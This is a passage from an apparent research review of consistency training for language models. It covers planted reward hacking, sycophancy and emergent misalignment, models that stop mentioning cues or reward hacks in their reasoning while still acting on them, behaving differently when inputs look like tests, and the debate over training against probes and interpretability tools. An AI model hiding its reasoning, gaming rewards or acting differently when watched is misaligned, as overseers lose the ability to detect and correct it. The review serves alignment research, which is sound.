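If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the best of k independent answers makes the fault at least as common as it is in a single answer, and a larger k can't make it rarer. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds. This is because the fault rate among chosen answers is the average of η at the top score, which tends to be higher than the score of a random answer.

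Suppose half of a model's answers score high and 60% of those show the fault, while only 20% of the low-scoring half do. A single answer shows the fault 40% of the time. If the model writes two answers, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores high, so the chosen answer shows the fault this often:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

With four answers the rate is 57.5%, and it can't exceed 60% no matter how many answers the model writes. If the high-scoring answers were instead the better ones, choosing from two would cut the rate from 40% to 30%.

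A developer could apply the theorem before training by scoring some answers and checking whether faulty ones tend to score higher. The theorem covers only the answers chosen for training and doesn't predict how a model changes after training on them. It also doesn't apply to BCT, ACT or self-refinement, which don't choose among scored answers.

When Africa and Mani sorted answers from the experiments into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually differed by less than 10 points between groups. With diverse decoding, the instruction-tuned 70B model's reward-hacking rate ranged from 47% to 56% across the groups, so selecting answers by score could hardly change the rate by more than nine points. Many of the changes after training were larger, so selection doesn't explain most of them.

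One curve did slope. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, the highest-scoring answers showed reward hacking less often than the lowest-scoring ones. The paper's appendix links this slope to amplification, but under the theorem it predicts a decrease in reward hacking, which did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

### Training without any choice

To find out what else could be responsible, Africa and Mani removed or changed parts of the training procedure. They first varied the number of answers from 1 to 16 in Llama-3.1-8B with planted reward hacking. With one answer, there was nothing to choose from, but reward hacking still fell by 22.0% with self-rewarding, 17.1% with self-confidence and 14.6% with diverse decoding. With 16 answers, it fell by 7.3%, 9.8% and 9.8%, respectively.

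These percentages are probably relative to the test's starting rate of 22.78% (41 hacks in 180 responses), because almost all the changes are multiples of 1/41. If so, self-rewarding led to nine fewer hacks with one answer and three fewer with 16, a difference too small to show which number of answers is better. The result is still evidence that the fault can shrink without selection.

A control called greedy self-training supports this. The model writes one answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and then trains on it. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, more than with self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding. Emergent misalignment fell by 0.8 points, in 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, although it rose with four of the five methods that select or revise answers. Africa and Mani therefore suggest that training a model on its own answers weakens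 reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while selecting answers strengthens sycophancy.

Multi-view consistency gives the best evidence about selection, because it uses greedy answers, as the control does, and adds only a filter. On matched models, sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with the filter than without it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and this was one of several comparisons, so the evidence is modest. The other methods also sample more randomly than the control, which could affect their results. When an outside reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was 1.5 points.

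The source of the training answers also affected the result. Replacing half of them with answers from an 8B model without the planted fault increased the fall in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Replacing half with answers from the stronger instruction-tuned 70B model reduced the fall from 24.9% to 2.4%, so better answers evidently don't guarantee a better result. The two starting figures should have matched because neither involved any replacement, and the gap between them gives some idea of the noise.

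Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. In a general sense this is almost bound to be true. If a model trains on unaltered samples of its own answers, the average first update is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers y to a prompt always add up to 1:

sum of p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = gradient of the sum of p(y) = 0

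Any systematic effect at the start of training must therefore come from some difference between the training answers and ordinary samples. The experiments don't show which difference causes the effect.

Length is one candidate, since the training answers could be no longer than 256 tokens. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse emergent misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

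### Brittle and coherent faults

To explain why some faults shrink and others grow, Africa and Mani argue that reward hacking and emergent misalignment are brittle, so they vary when the wording or the sampling changes. They argue that sycophancy is coherent and takes the same form each time.

Training a model on its own most common answer could reduce a fault that takes many forms but strengthen one that always takes the same form. Suppose one model games its tests 60% of the time, in six different ways that each make up 10% of its answers, and gives the same honest answer the other 40%. The honest answer is the most common, so training on it reduces the fault. If a second model says "Yes, that's right" to 60% of wrong answers, the same training makes that fault more common. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that training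 on a majority vote strengthens whichever behaviour dominates, and that it strengthens stock refusals more than varied harmful answers.

One possible explanation for the different outcomes is that the most probable answers were more honest in the reward hacking case and more sycophantic in the sycophancy case. The two faults were about equally common before the training, so frequency alone can't account for the difference, which gives this explanation some support. But if it were right, self-confidence scores should have correlated with the fault, and the measured curves were mostly flat.

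Africa and Mani's direct test of coherence is weak. They compared an 8B and a 70B model's answers to the same prompts and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This measures whether two different models agree, but the explanation is about whether one model behaves consistently. Divisor problems also have more formulaic answers than a varied set of tasks that a model can game. A better test would reword each prompt, sample one model many times and record how often the fault recurs in the same form.

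Other evidence on emergent misalignment is mixed. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires in various roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models' answers varied more when the same question was repeated in the same role, which is consistent with a brittle fault.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found more coherent misalignment in models trained on risky financial advice, the kind of data that Africa and Mani used. When given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, such a model almost always identified with the misaligned one. It also recognised 99% of its most harmful answers as its own. A model trained on insecure code identified with the aligned system every time and recognised only 14% of its most harmful answers as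 its own. Whether emergent misalignment is coherent may therefore depend on the training data.

Emergent misalignment may also shrink simply because further training easily overwrites it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely in a model trained on insecure code. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training mostly removed borderline cases. On the judge's scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores are worse, the share of answers scoring below 40 fell by 6.7 percentage points, but the share scoring below 20 fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

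### Why sycophancy fell in earlier experiments

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, while Africa and Mani found that both increased it on average. Africa and Mani argue that their models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault, and training taught the models to repeat it.

Their own example doesn't fit this explanation. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so copying the model's answer to it should reduce sycophancy. Lost ability may explain the rise better. The two prompts also end in different words, so ACT has few shared closing tokens to compare.

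The trigger-phrase experiment that Gautam and colleagues included among their six threats is a better test, and Gautam and Shah describe it in more detail in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*. They trained three models on harmful advice together with a system prompt that described the fault, for example that the model's sports advice encourages risky behaviour. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions without the prompt, but with it, those trained on sports advice did so 28.9% to 40.4% of the time.

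Gautam and Shah then trained each model with BCT, using about 200 answers it had given without the prompt as targets. This almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced them only partly, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. BCT also worked on paraphrases of the prompt and on indirect versions, which produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time in the sports models. These results support the idea that BCT spreads good behaviour when the clean answers are good, even in a model with a planted fault.

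A reader of the post asked whether BCT had also taught the models to ignore system prompts in general. When told "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the original models gave misaligned answers 60.1% of the time on average, while the models trained with BCT did so only about 11–17% of the time. That drop is good for safety in this case, but it would also happen if the models now paid less attention to any system prompt, including one that a developer needs them to follow.

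### Larger models and natural faults

In the 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, although it had usually fallen in the smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points, and spurious correlation fell in nine, by 25.5 points. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average. The ten runs for each fault used only two faulty models, each trained with five methods, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate models would be.

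Africa and Mani suggest that larger models game tests more coherently, which would make the fault harder to remove, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, brittleness depends on the model as well as the fault, and a developer can't rely on a test in a smaller model to predict whether consistency training will help a larger one.

Planted faults may also be less stable than natural ones. The sycophantic models learned their fault from about 20 examples, while an ordinary model's faults can develop over long training that rewards them in many situations. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They expect scheming to be coherent, so by their account consistency training could strengthen it. But a scheming model might answer every clean prompt well, in which case the training would copy good answers and leave the hidden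 goal unchanged.

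## Evidence that training hid an influence instead of removing it

Training has hidden an influence only if the influence persists while its visible sign weakens, so an overseer has to measure both. The overseer can measure a cue's influence by adding the cue to a prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. The visible sign may be a mention of the cue in the model's reasoning, a probe's output or a score from another interpretability tool.

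Suppose a user's hint changes a model's answer on 20 of 100 questions, and the model mentions the hint in 15 of those 20 responses. If the hint changes only 4 answers after training and the model mentions it in 3 of them, the influence has shrunk and what remains is as visible as before. If the hint still changes 20 answers but the model mentions it in only 2, training has hidden the influence. Results can also be mixed, so the share of changed answers that don't mention the hint can mislead without the count. If the hint changes 4 answers after training and the model mentions it in none, that share has risen from 25% to 100%, but the number of such answers has fallen from 5 to 4.

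### Models that stopped mentioning a cue

BCT trains a model to give its clean answer to a wrapped prompt. A clean answer never mentions the cue, so the training also discourages the model from mentioning it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* tested whether models keep following cues they no longer mention.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, both of which reasoned in writing before they answered. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, which the user presented as someone else's. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set than the training questions. Besides the training cue, the test used five new ones:

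- a suggested answer
- an irrelevant fact about one option
- a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which a black square marks the right option, followed by a question in which it marks a wrong one

They used two measures:

switch rate = questions where the model picks the cued option only when the cue is present / all questions

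verbalisation rate = switched questions where the response refers to the cue / switched questions

BCT reduced switching on the training cue in both models. On the new cues, it reduced switching in Llama but not significantly in GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS became more likely to stick to a planted earlier answer. The verbalisation rate fell substantially in both models, on the training cue and on average across the new cues. It changed little in control models trained on their own clean answers to clean prompts, so the consistency objective caused the fall, rather than fine-tuning in general.

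A lower verbalisation rate could have a harmless explanation. The models answered at most about a quarter of these questions correctly, and the researchers drew one response per prompt, so some switches must have happened by chance. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch, 10 by chance and 20 because of the cue, and the model mentions the cue in 15 of those 20. The verbalisation rate is 15/30, or 50%. If training cuts the cue-driven switches to 4 and the model mentions the cue in 3 of them, the rate falls to 3/14, or 21%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 75% of cue-driven switches. The rate would also fall if BCT mostly removed the switches in which the model had mentioned the cue.

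GPT-OSS's results on the new cues are hard to explain in either of these ways. The model switched about as often after BCT as before but mentioned the cues less, so it probably made more silent switches. This is good evidence that BCT hid the cues' influence.

An overseer may lose less in practice than the researchers measured, because they counted as a mention any text that would make no sense without the cue, including oblique references that a monitor who didn't know about the cue might miss. They tested only BCT, but they expect ACT to discourage mentions of the cue too.

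### Rewarding outcomes and leaving the reasoning free

The same researchers proposed rate matching consistency training, which rewards a model for choosing the cued option equally often with and without the cue. It works as follows:

1. Sample 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one.
2. Mark each response T = 1 if it picks the cued option and T = 0 if it doesn't.
3. Calculate the share of responses that pick it on the wrapped prompt (p) and on the clean prompt (p_ref).
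4. Reward each response to the wrapped prompt according to the formula below, and use reinforcement learning to make well-rewarded responses more likely.

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

If the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that picks that option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero. The formula doesn't depend on what the model writes before its answer, so a response that discusses the cue and then picks another option gets the same reward as one that picks another option without mentioning the cue.

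Rate matching reduced switching on the training cue less than BCT did. On the new cues, it reduced switching as much as BCT in Llama and more in GPT-OSS, but it didn't significantly lower the verbalisation rate for any new cue. The Llama result also counts against the idea that chance switches explain why BCT lowered the verbalisation rate. Since both methods reduced switching on the new cues equally, chance switches should have lowered both verbalisation rates by about the same amount.

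Rate matching doesn't guarantee that training won't hide an influence. GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often after rate matching. If nearly all the responses that mention a cue also follow it, penalizing the model for following it will make mentions rarer too. Rate matching also needed about four times as much compute as BCT. It used only 64 questions but sampled 16,384 responses (64 × 2 × 128), while BCT used 4,096 training examples.

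Matching rates can also make a model look better than it is when it has simply become less responsive. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that after rate matching, Gemma-2-2B answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that prefers D seems to resist every cue that points to another letter. When they corrected for this, rate matching had removed only 18% of cue following for cues placed just after the answer options, compared with 36% for BCT.

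### A penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

The clearest case from a leading laboratory happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacks) also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They measure different things:

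| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61%, relative to the start |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26%, relative to the start |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% therefore measures how much less the model used certain words, not how many fewer hacks it discussed openly. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start would have grown to 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model probably still mentioned most hacks but wrote less about them.

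These figures meet both conditions for hiding, because hacking became more common while signs of it in the text became rarer. In Google's comparison run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. However, each condition had only one run, and the size of the effect may differ for other developers' models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

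The result concerns text, so it is weak evidence about the model's internals. The steps that produce reward hacks must still have been active in some form, and a probe might have detected them as easily at the end of the run as at the start. The model may have formed the same plans as before and left them out of its written reasoning, or it may have learned to hack without working out a plan in words. An overseer could look for the plans in the model's activations in the first case, but there might be no plan to find in the second.

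By analogy, a penalty on the distance between activations could weaken the signs of an influence in the activations themselves, but this claim needs its own evidence.

### The circuit that carries a hint

Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence that training had hidden a cue's influence instead of removing it. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, using the same multiple-choice questions for all four methods. The training cue was a suggested answer, always placed before the question. The models answered with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have mentioned the cue.

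Earlier work found a small circuit through which hints affect these models' answers. "Reader" heads attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and "writer" heads pass on much of its effect. For the wrong answers that cues still caused after consistency training, Gupta and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, about as many as before training. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

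The circuit therefore survived training, but this isn't evidence that training hid the influence. If training had moved the influence to unmonitored parts of the network, replacing the known heads would have corrected fewer errors. An overseer who monitored these heads before training could apparently keep monitoring them afterward. The test is less informative about the trained cue, because most of the remaining errors came from other kinds of cue.

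The cases that training fixed are harder to judge. A model that gives the right answer may no longer pick up the hint, or it may pick it up and cancel its effect later. To tell which, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and checked how many of the fixes each block reproduced. With ACT and attention matching, each of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the fixes on its own, and the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Most of the change happened before the hint reached the circuit, as we would expect if training had weakened the hint's influence.

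BCT's result in Llama was less reassuring. Copying attention weights from the layers after the circuit reproduced a quarter of the fixes, so some of BCT's effect there may come from later layers cancelling the influence. However, Gupta and colleagues had only one training run for this test and copied only attention weights.

Attention patterns are some evidence that ACT and attention matching weakened the hint early on. In Gemma, the reader heads' attention to the hint fell by about a fifth on questions that these methods had fixed, but by 2% or less on questions where the hint still worked. This is only a correlation, so the change in attention may not have caused the fixes.

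A developer could still easily mistake a local fix for a general one. When the suggested answer came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of cue following on the test questions. When it came after the answer options, ACT and attention matching removed only 14–28%. This influence is not hard to see, but a test that always put the suggested answer first would miss it.

Training also removed influence that a user might want to keep. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added a hint toward either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint by about the same amount. Ignoring every hint is the easiest way to satisfy a consistency loss, and 80% of the hints in training were wrong.

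### Neurons that only look clearer

An older case involves a design that was meant to make neurons easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that determines how active each MLP neuron is with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the largest numbers. One strongly active neuron therefore suppresses the others, which makes the network more likely to represent each feature with its own neuron. People who didn't know which model they were looking at could quickly find a clear meaning for 60% of the neurons in models that used softmax this way, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

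The design had hurt performance until the researchers added a normalisation step after it, and that step may let other features through in a less visible form. Suppose one feature activates a single neuron, giving (4, 0, 0, 0), and another is spread over four, giving (1, −1, 1, −1). The new function turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Someone looking for strongly active neurons would notice the first and probably overlook the second. But normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the second list back into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next layer receives that feature at full strength.

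Here the network's design allows an escape described in the theory of uniformity penalties, in which a network shrinks an influence instead of removing it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new function may have made some features clearer by hiding others. They had only partial evidence of this and still considered the design an improvement overall.

Anthropic's researchers later moved to sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the reason. Even when few neurons are active, a network can sometimes predict text better if each neuron responds to several features than if its neurons represent fewer features cleanly.

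### Concepts that carry more than their names suggest

Concept bottleneck models are another attempt to design a readable network. A network that identifies birds, for example, first scores concepts that people have named, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. An overseer can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

The scores can carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose a network tends to give "red wing" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, although their wings are equally red. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the next layer can treat anything above 0.94 as a sign of the second species. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the next layer would remove this difference, and any drop in accuracy would show how much the network had relied on it.

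Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training of these models makes each concept score predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. They propose penalizing this extra information, known as leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) separately measures leakage about the final answer and leakage about other concepts. These measures predicted well how a model responds when someone corrects a concept by hand.

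Leakage shows that a layer can match human labels well while it also carries extra information that the network uses. A consistency penalty has the same weakness when it makes activations look alike but leaves a small difference that later layers use. Leakage isn't a clear case of training hiding an influence, though, because nobody has shown that the extra information was easier to see before training.

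### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

How easily researchers can find an influence also depends on how the model acquired it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

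They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' internals. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They applied it to activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. Using its answers, an investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average.

Szablewski and colleagues also used the quirky models' answers to train "student" models that started from a different base model. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

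The behaviour was just as common, but an overseer who saw only the fall from 41.1% to 16.3% might conclude that most of the influence had gone. However, the fall doesn't show that training the students hid anything. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces throughout a model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. The oracle may have been detecting these traces in the teachers rather than the mechanism behind the quirk. The students learned from more ordinary-looking answers, which may have left fewer traces.

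Both explanations are reasons for caution when testing consistency training on planted faults. A tool may find a fault in the original model because of how researchers planted it, then stop finding it after further training of any kind. Mixing unrelated text into the training data doesn't reliably make such tests more realistic. In eight comparisons, it made quirks substantially harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

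### Consistency between tests and deployment

Some models behave better when an input looks like a test. Consistency training could reduce this difference by teaching a model to behave the same whether or not it sees signs of a test, using its behaviour in either tests or real use as the reference.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs that look like tests and 8% of inputs that look like real use. If developers take the real-use inputs as the reference, training raises the rate in tests towards 8%. The model gets no safer, but the tests become more representative, so developers can measure the problem and reduce it with ordinary safety training. If they take the test inputs as the reference, training lowers the rate in real use towards 1%, which seems more attractive.

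Elstner, one of the researchers behind rate matching, thinks that training for consistent outputs would produce a model that almost always assumes it is being tested, at least on the training inputs. It would then behave the same on both kinds of input, so the training would have nothing left to correct. The model may still distinguish tests from real use, and misbehave on an input that seems real enough. The matching outputs wouldn't reveal this, because the 8% could return only in situations that the training didn't include.

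The choice of method matters because a model's remarks about being tested are useful evidence. If a model writes "this looks like an evaluation" and then behaves unusually well, developers have reason to distrust the result. BCT would train the model to respond as it does to an input that doesn't look like a test, and that response usually contains no such remark. The model might then stop mentioning tests while still reacting to them. Rate matching wouldn't penalise the remark directly. It also doesn't need a clean version of each input, which helps because developers may not be able to remove every sign of a test. They can instead push the rates on many versions of a task towards their average.

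The rate matching paper doesn't yet recommend consistency training for deployed models. If another part of training rewards a model for behaving differently in tests, the model may learn to look consistent only where developers check. The paper suggests training a separate copy for consistency and comparing it with the original. If the original misbehaves on 1% of a test's inputs and the copy on 8%, the original may have been reacting to signs of a test.

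Applying consistency training to a copy leaves the deployed model and its remarks unchanged. A difference between the two models is only a reason to investigate, because the training can alter the copy in other ways, as it did when Gemma came to prefer the letter D. Finding no difference doesn't prove good behaviour either, because the copy may have learned to be consistent only on the training inputs.

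### Checks that separate removal from hiding

A developer should start by measuring the influence itself, without relying on what the model says about it. Drawing many responses to each prompt, with and without the cue, keeps chance switches from being counted as influence. The developer should report both the number and the share of cases where the cue influences the answer and the model doesn't mention it. The measurement should use the model's full written answers, because Gupta and colleagues found that the letter read from a model's first output token disagreed with its full answer on up to a fifth of prompts. The tests should also include new cues, new positions, and a control model trained on the same answers without the cue.

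If the behaviour has improved, interventions can show whether the model has removed the influence or cancels it. In the earlier example, a hint raises option B's score from 2 to 6 and a later layer brings it back to 2. A researcher can replace that layer's output on the wrapped prompt with its output on the clean one, where it subtracts nothing. The score then rises to 6, which shows that the earlier layers still respond to the hint. If training had removed the hint's influence before that layer, the score would stay at 2. In a real model, the researcher has to try many layers and combinations of components, because several may each cancel part of the influence.

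If an internal sign of the influence weakens, researchers need a different check, because the detector may have stopped working. They can retrain the detector on the new model's activations and test it on cases where the cue has been shown to still change the answer. If it misses those, its failure to detect the influence elsewhere is only weak evidence that the influence is gone. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest repeating this test on models that acquired the same behaviour in different ways, and keeping the original model, since their tools generally worked best when comparing the new model with the original.

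Further training can also bring back a behaviour that a model has only suppressed. Gupta and colleagues trained their models for another 125 steps on harmless instructions, and cue following rose for all four methods. But it also rose in the original models, which had never had consistency training. After subtracting that increase, none of the Gemma models showed a relapse clearly larger than the variation between runs. Without this comparison, the rise would have looked like evidence that training had hidden the influence.

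## The dispute over using model internals in training

To check whether training removed an influence or hid it, overseers need tools that examine the trained model's internals, such as probes and activation swaps. ACT and several related methods train on the same kind of internal information that these tools use, so they might make the tools less effective. Researchers disagree about whether developers should take that risk, but the debate is mostly about training against detectors of bad behaviour, such as a probe for deception. It isn't obvious how much of it applies to penalties that only encourage uniformity.

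### Keeping interpretability as a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be deadly. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." His reason is that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect.

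Suppose a model forms harmful plans on 100 out of a million inputs, and a detector flags 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the model is much safer, but the detector misses the 20 that remain. The overseer gets no alarms and can't tell this model from one that forms no harmful plans.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on what an analysis of that method finds. He argued that they need the analysis as a held-out test for misbehaviour. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising signs of bad intent in written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and made it harder to detect. The Gemini run later showed a similar pattern, but both cases concern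 text rather than activations.

Mowshowitz also warns about indirect pressure. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating on some coding exercises, and developers fix those exercises. They haven't trained on the monitor's output, but any exercises where the model cheats unnoticed stay in the training set and keep rewarding the cheating.

Taken literally, the rule forbids modularity losses, sparsity penalties and ACT, because they all train on how a model produces its output. It also forbids BCT on written reasoning, but it allows rate matching, which scores only the final answer. Mowshowitz's reason for the rule covers fewer cases than the rule itself, though. Nobody discovers that a model is misbehaving by counting its nonzero weights, so training on that count weakens oversight much less than training on the signals overseers use to detect misbehavior.

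### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on such training but doesn't claim that developers should already use it on their most capable models. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that all training optimises some measurable stand-in for what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to rule out training on internals. Whether training on internals does more harm than training on behaviour is an empirical question.

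Internals might also help developers specify things they can't specify through outputs, such as whether a model acted well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes the related point that current methods all work by defining what a good output is. Those methods equally reward two models that give the same good answer by different mechanisms.

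Nanda's most useful argument is about how strong a penalty has to be. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the penalty, the penalty has to block every way around it that training could find. But if the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the penalty only has to be harder than learning the acceptable way, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution.

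Suppose a model would learn a shortcut in 100 training steps and the wanted solution in 150, and learning to get around the penalty on the shortcut takes another 80. The shortcut now takes 180 steps, so the model learns the wanted solution first. If no wanted solution exists, the model will eventually learn the shortcut and get around the penalty. Even if the model learns the wanted solution first, it may still learn the shortcut in a longer run if the shortcut earns a higher score.

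The same reasoning applies to consistency training. When a question is paired with a copy that adds an irrelevant hint, the acceptable solution is to ignore the hint. Developers should leave out pairs that have no acceptable solution, such as two logical expressions whose parentheses give them different values.

Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet by training on internals, since keeping them as a test only helps if the test works. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments experimental.

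### The commenters' rejoinder

Commenters on Nanda's post replied that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If a developer trains on activations and the signs of trouble disappear, they argued, the model may only have learned to hide them, and the developer has nothing deeper left to check.

Nanda answered that there is more than one way to read a model's internals, so if training makes linear probes useless, nonlinear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts may still work. He accepted that all of these might prove fragile too, but didn't want to rule out a promising field because of untested assumptions.

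The other reply was about the burden of proof. One commenter expected laboratories to use any method that seemed to stop reward hacking by training against an internal detector, until someone proved that it hid the problem. The commenter called this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof", and said that laboratories had treated written reasoning the same way. Nanda thought that outside researchers could easily test whether a method hid the problem. In his view, they would also have to show that the method did not work, or that it broke a tool people actually needed.

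Nanda is probably right that such tests are easy on planted faults, where researchers know what the model has learned. A laboratory training its newest model doesn't know this, and Nanda himself says it has no lie detector it can trust. Experiments on small models can therefore show that a method is risky much more easily than that a particular large model is fine. This is a reason to do the research he wants and to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the method.

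### Retraining the detector

Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the detector, such as by fitting a new probe every 100 steps. Developers who use a fixed probe can probably train another one afterwards, but repeatedly replacing the probe during training may push the model to stop representing the property in any form that a probe can read. One commenter objected that a model which had once moved a property into a new but readable form would probably do the same again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on the model to make the property unreadable.

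A later experiment mostly goes against his guess. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained three models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters against probes, two to be less harmful and one to be more honest. For the first goal, they fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. A probe gave each token a score z, positive if the token seemed harmful, and the main part of the loss was

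probe loss = average of max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or less adds none. Another term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

The models learned to satisfy the loss without changing their behaviour as intended when the probes were fixed. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common and the third model became more honest. The versions chosen for further tests kept at least 95% of the original models' average score on three tests of general ability. New probes fitted after training worked about as well as probes on the original models.

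This is good evidence that retraining doesn't always destroy readability, but it may not extend to the cases that worry Yudkowsky. A model probably has to represent whether a text is harmful to understand it at all, but it might more easily stop representing a hidden goal. The researchers also updated the probes on a fixed set of labelled responses. Success on such texts shows that the model still distinguishes harmful ones from harmless ones, but it is weaker evidence about harm the model might produce itself.

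The new behaviour also wasn't quite what a developer might want. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss penalised harmful content but didn't train the model to refuse.

Detectors can lose accuracy even when training uses only a model's outputs. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes tests on a model with about a billion parameters, which learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Probes that weren't used in training became much less accurate when a classifier had chosen the better response, but stayed accurate when other probes had chosen it. Newly trained probes worked well in both cases.

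*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews a similar result by Taufeeque and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, on a coding exercise that rewarded cheating. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, although a new probe trained on that exercise still detected the cheating perfectly. Following Mowshowitz's rule therefore isn't enough to preserve a detector. Developers also have to retest it after any substantial training, using cases where they know the right answer.

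### Whether the training signal reaches what the tool reads

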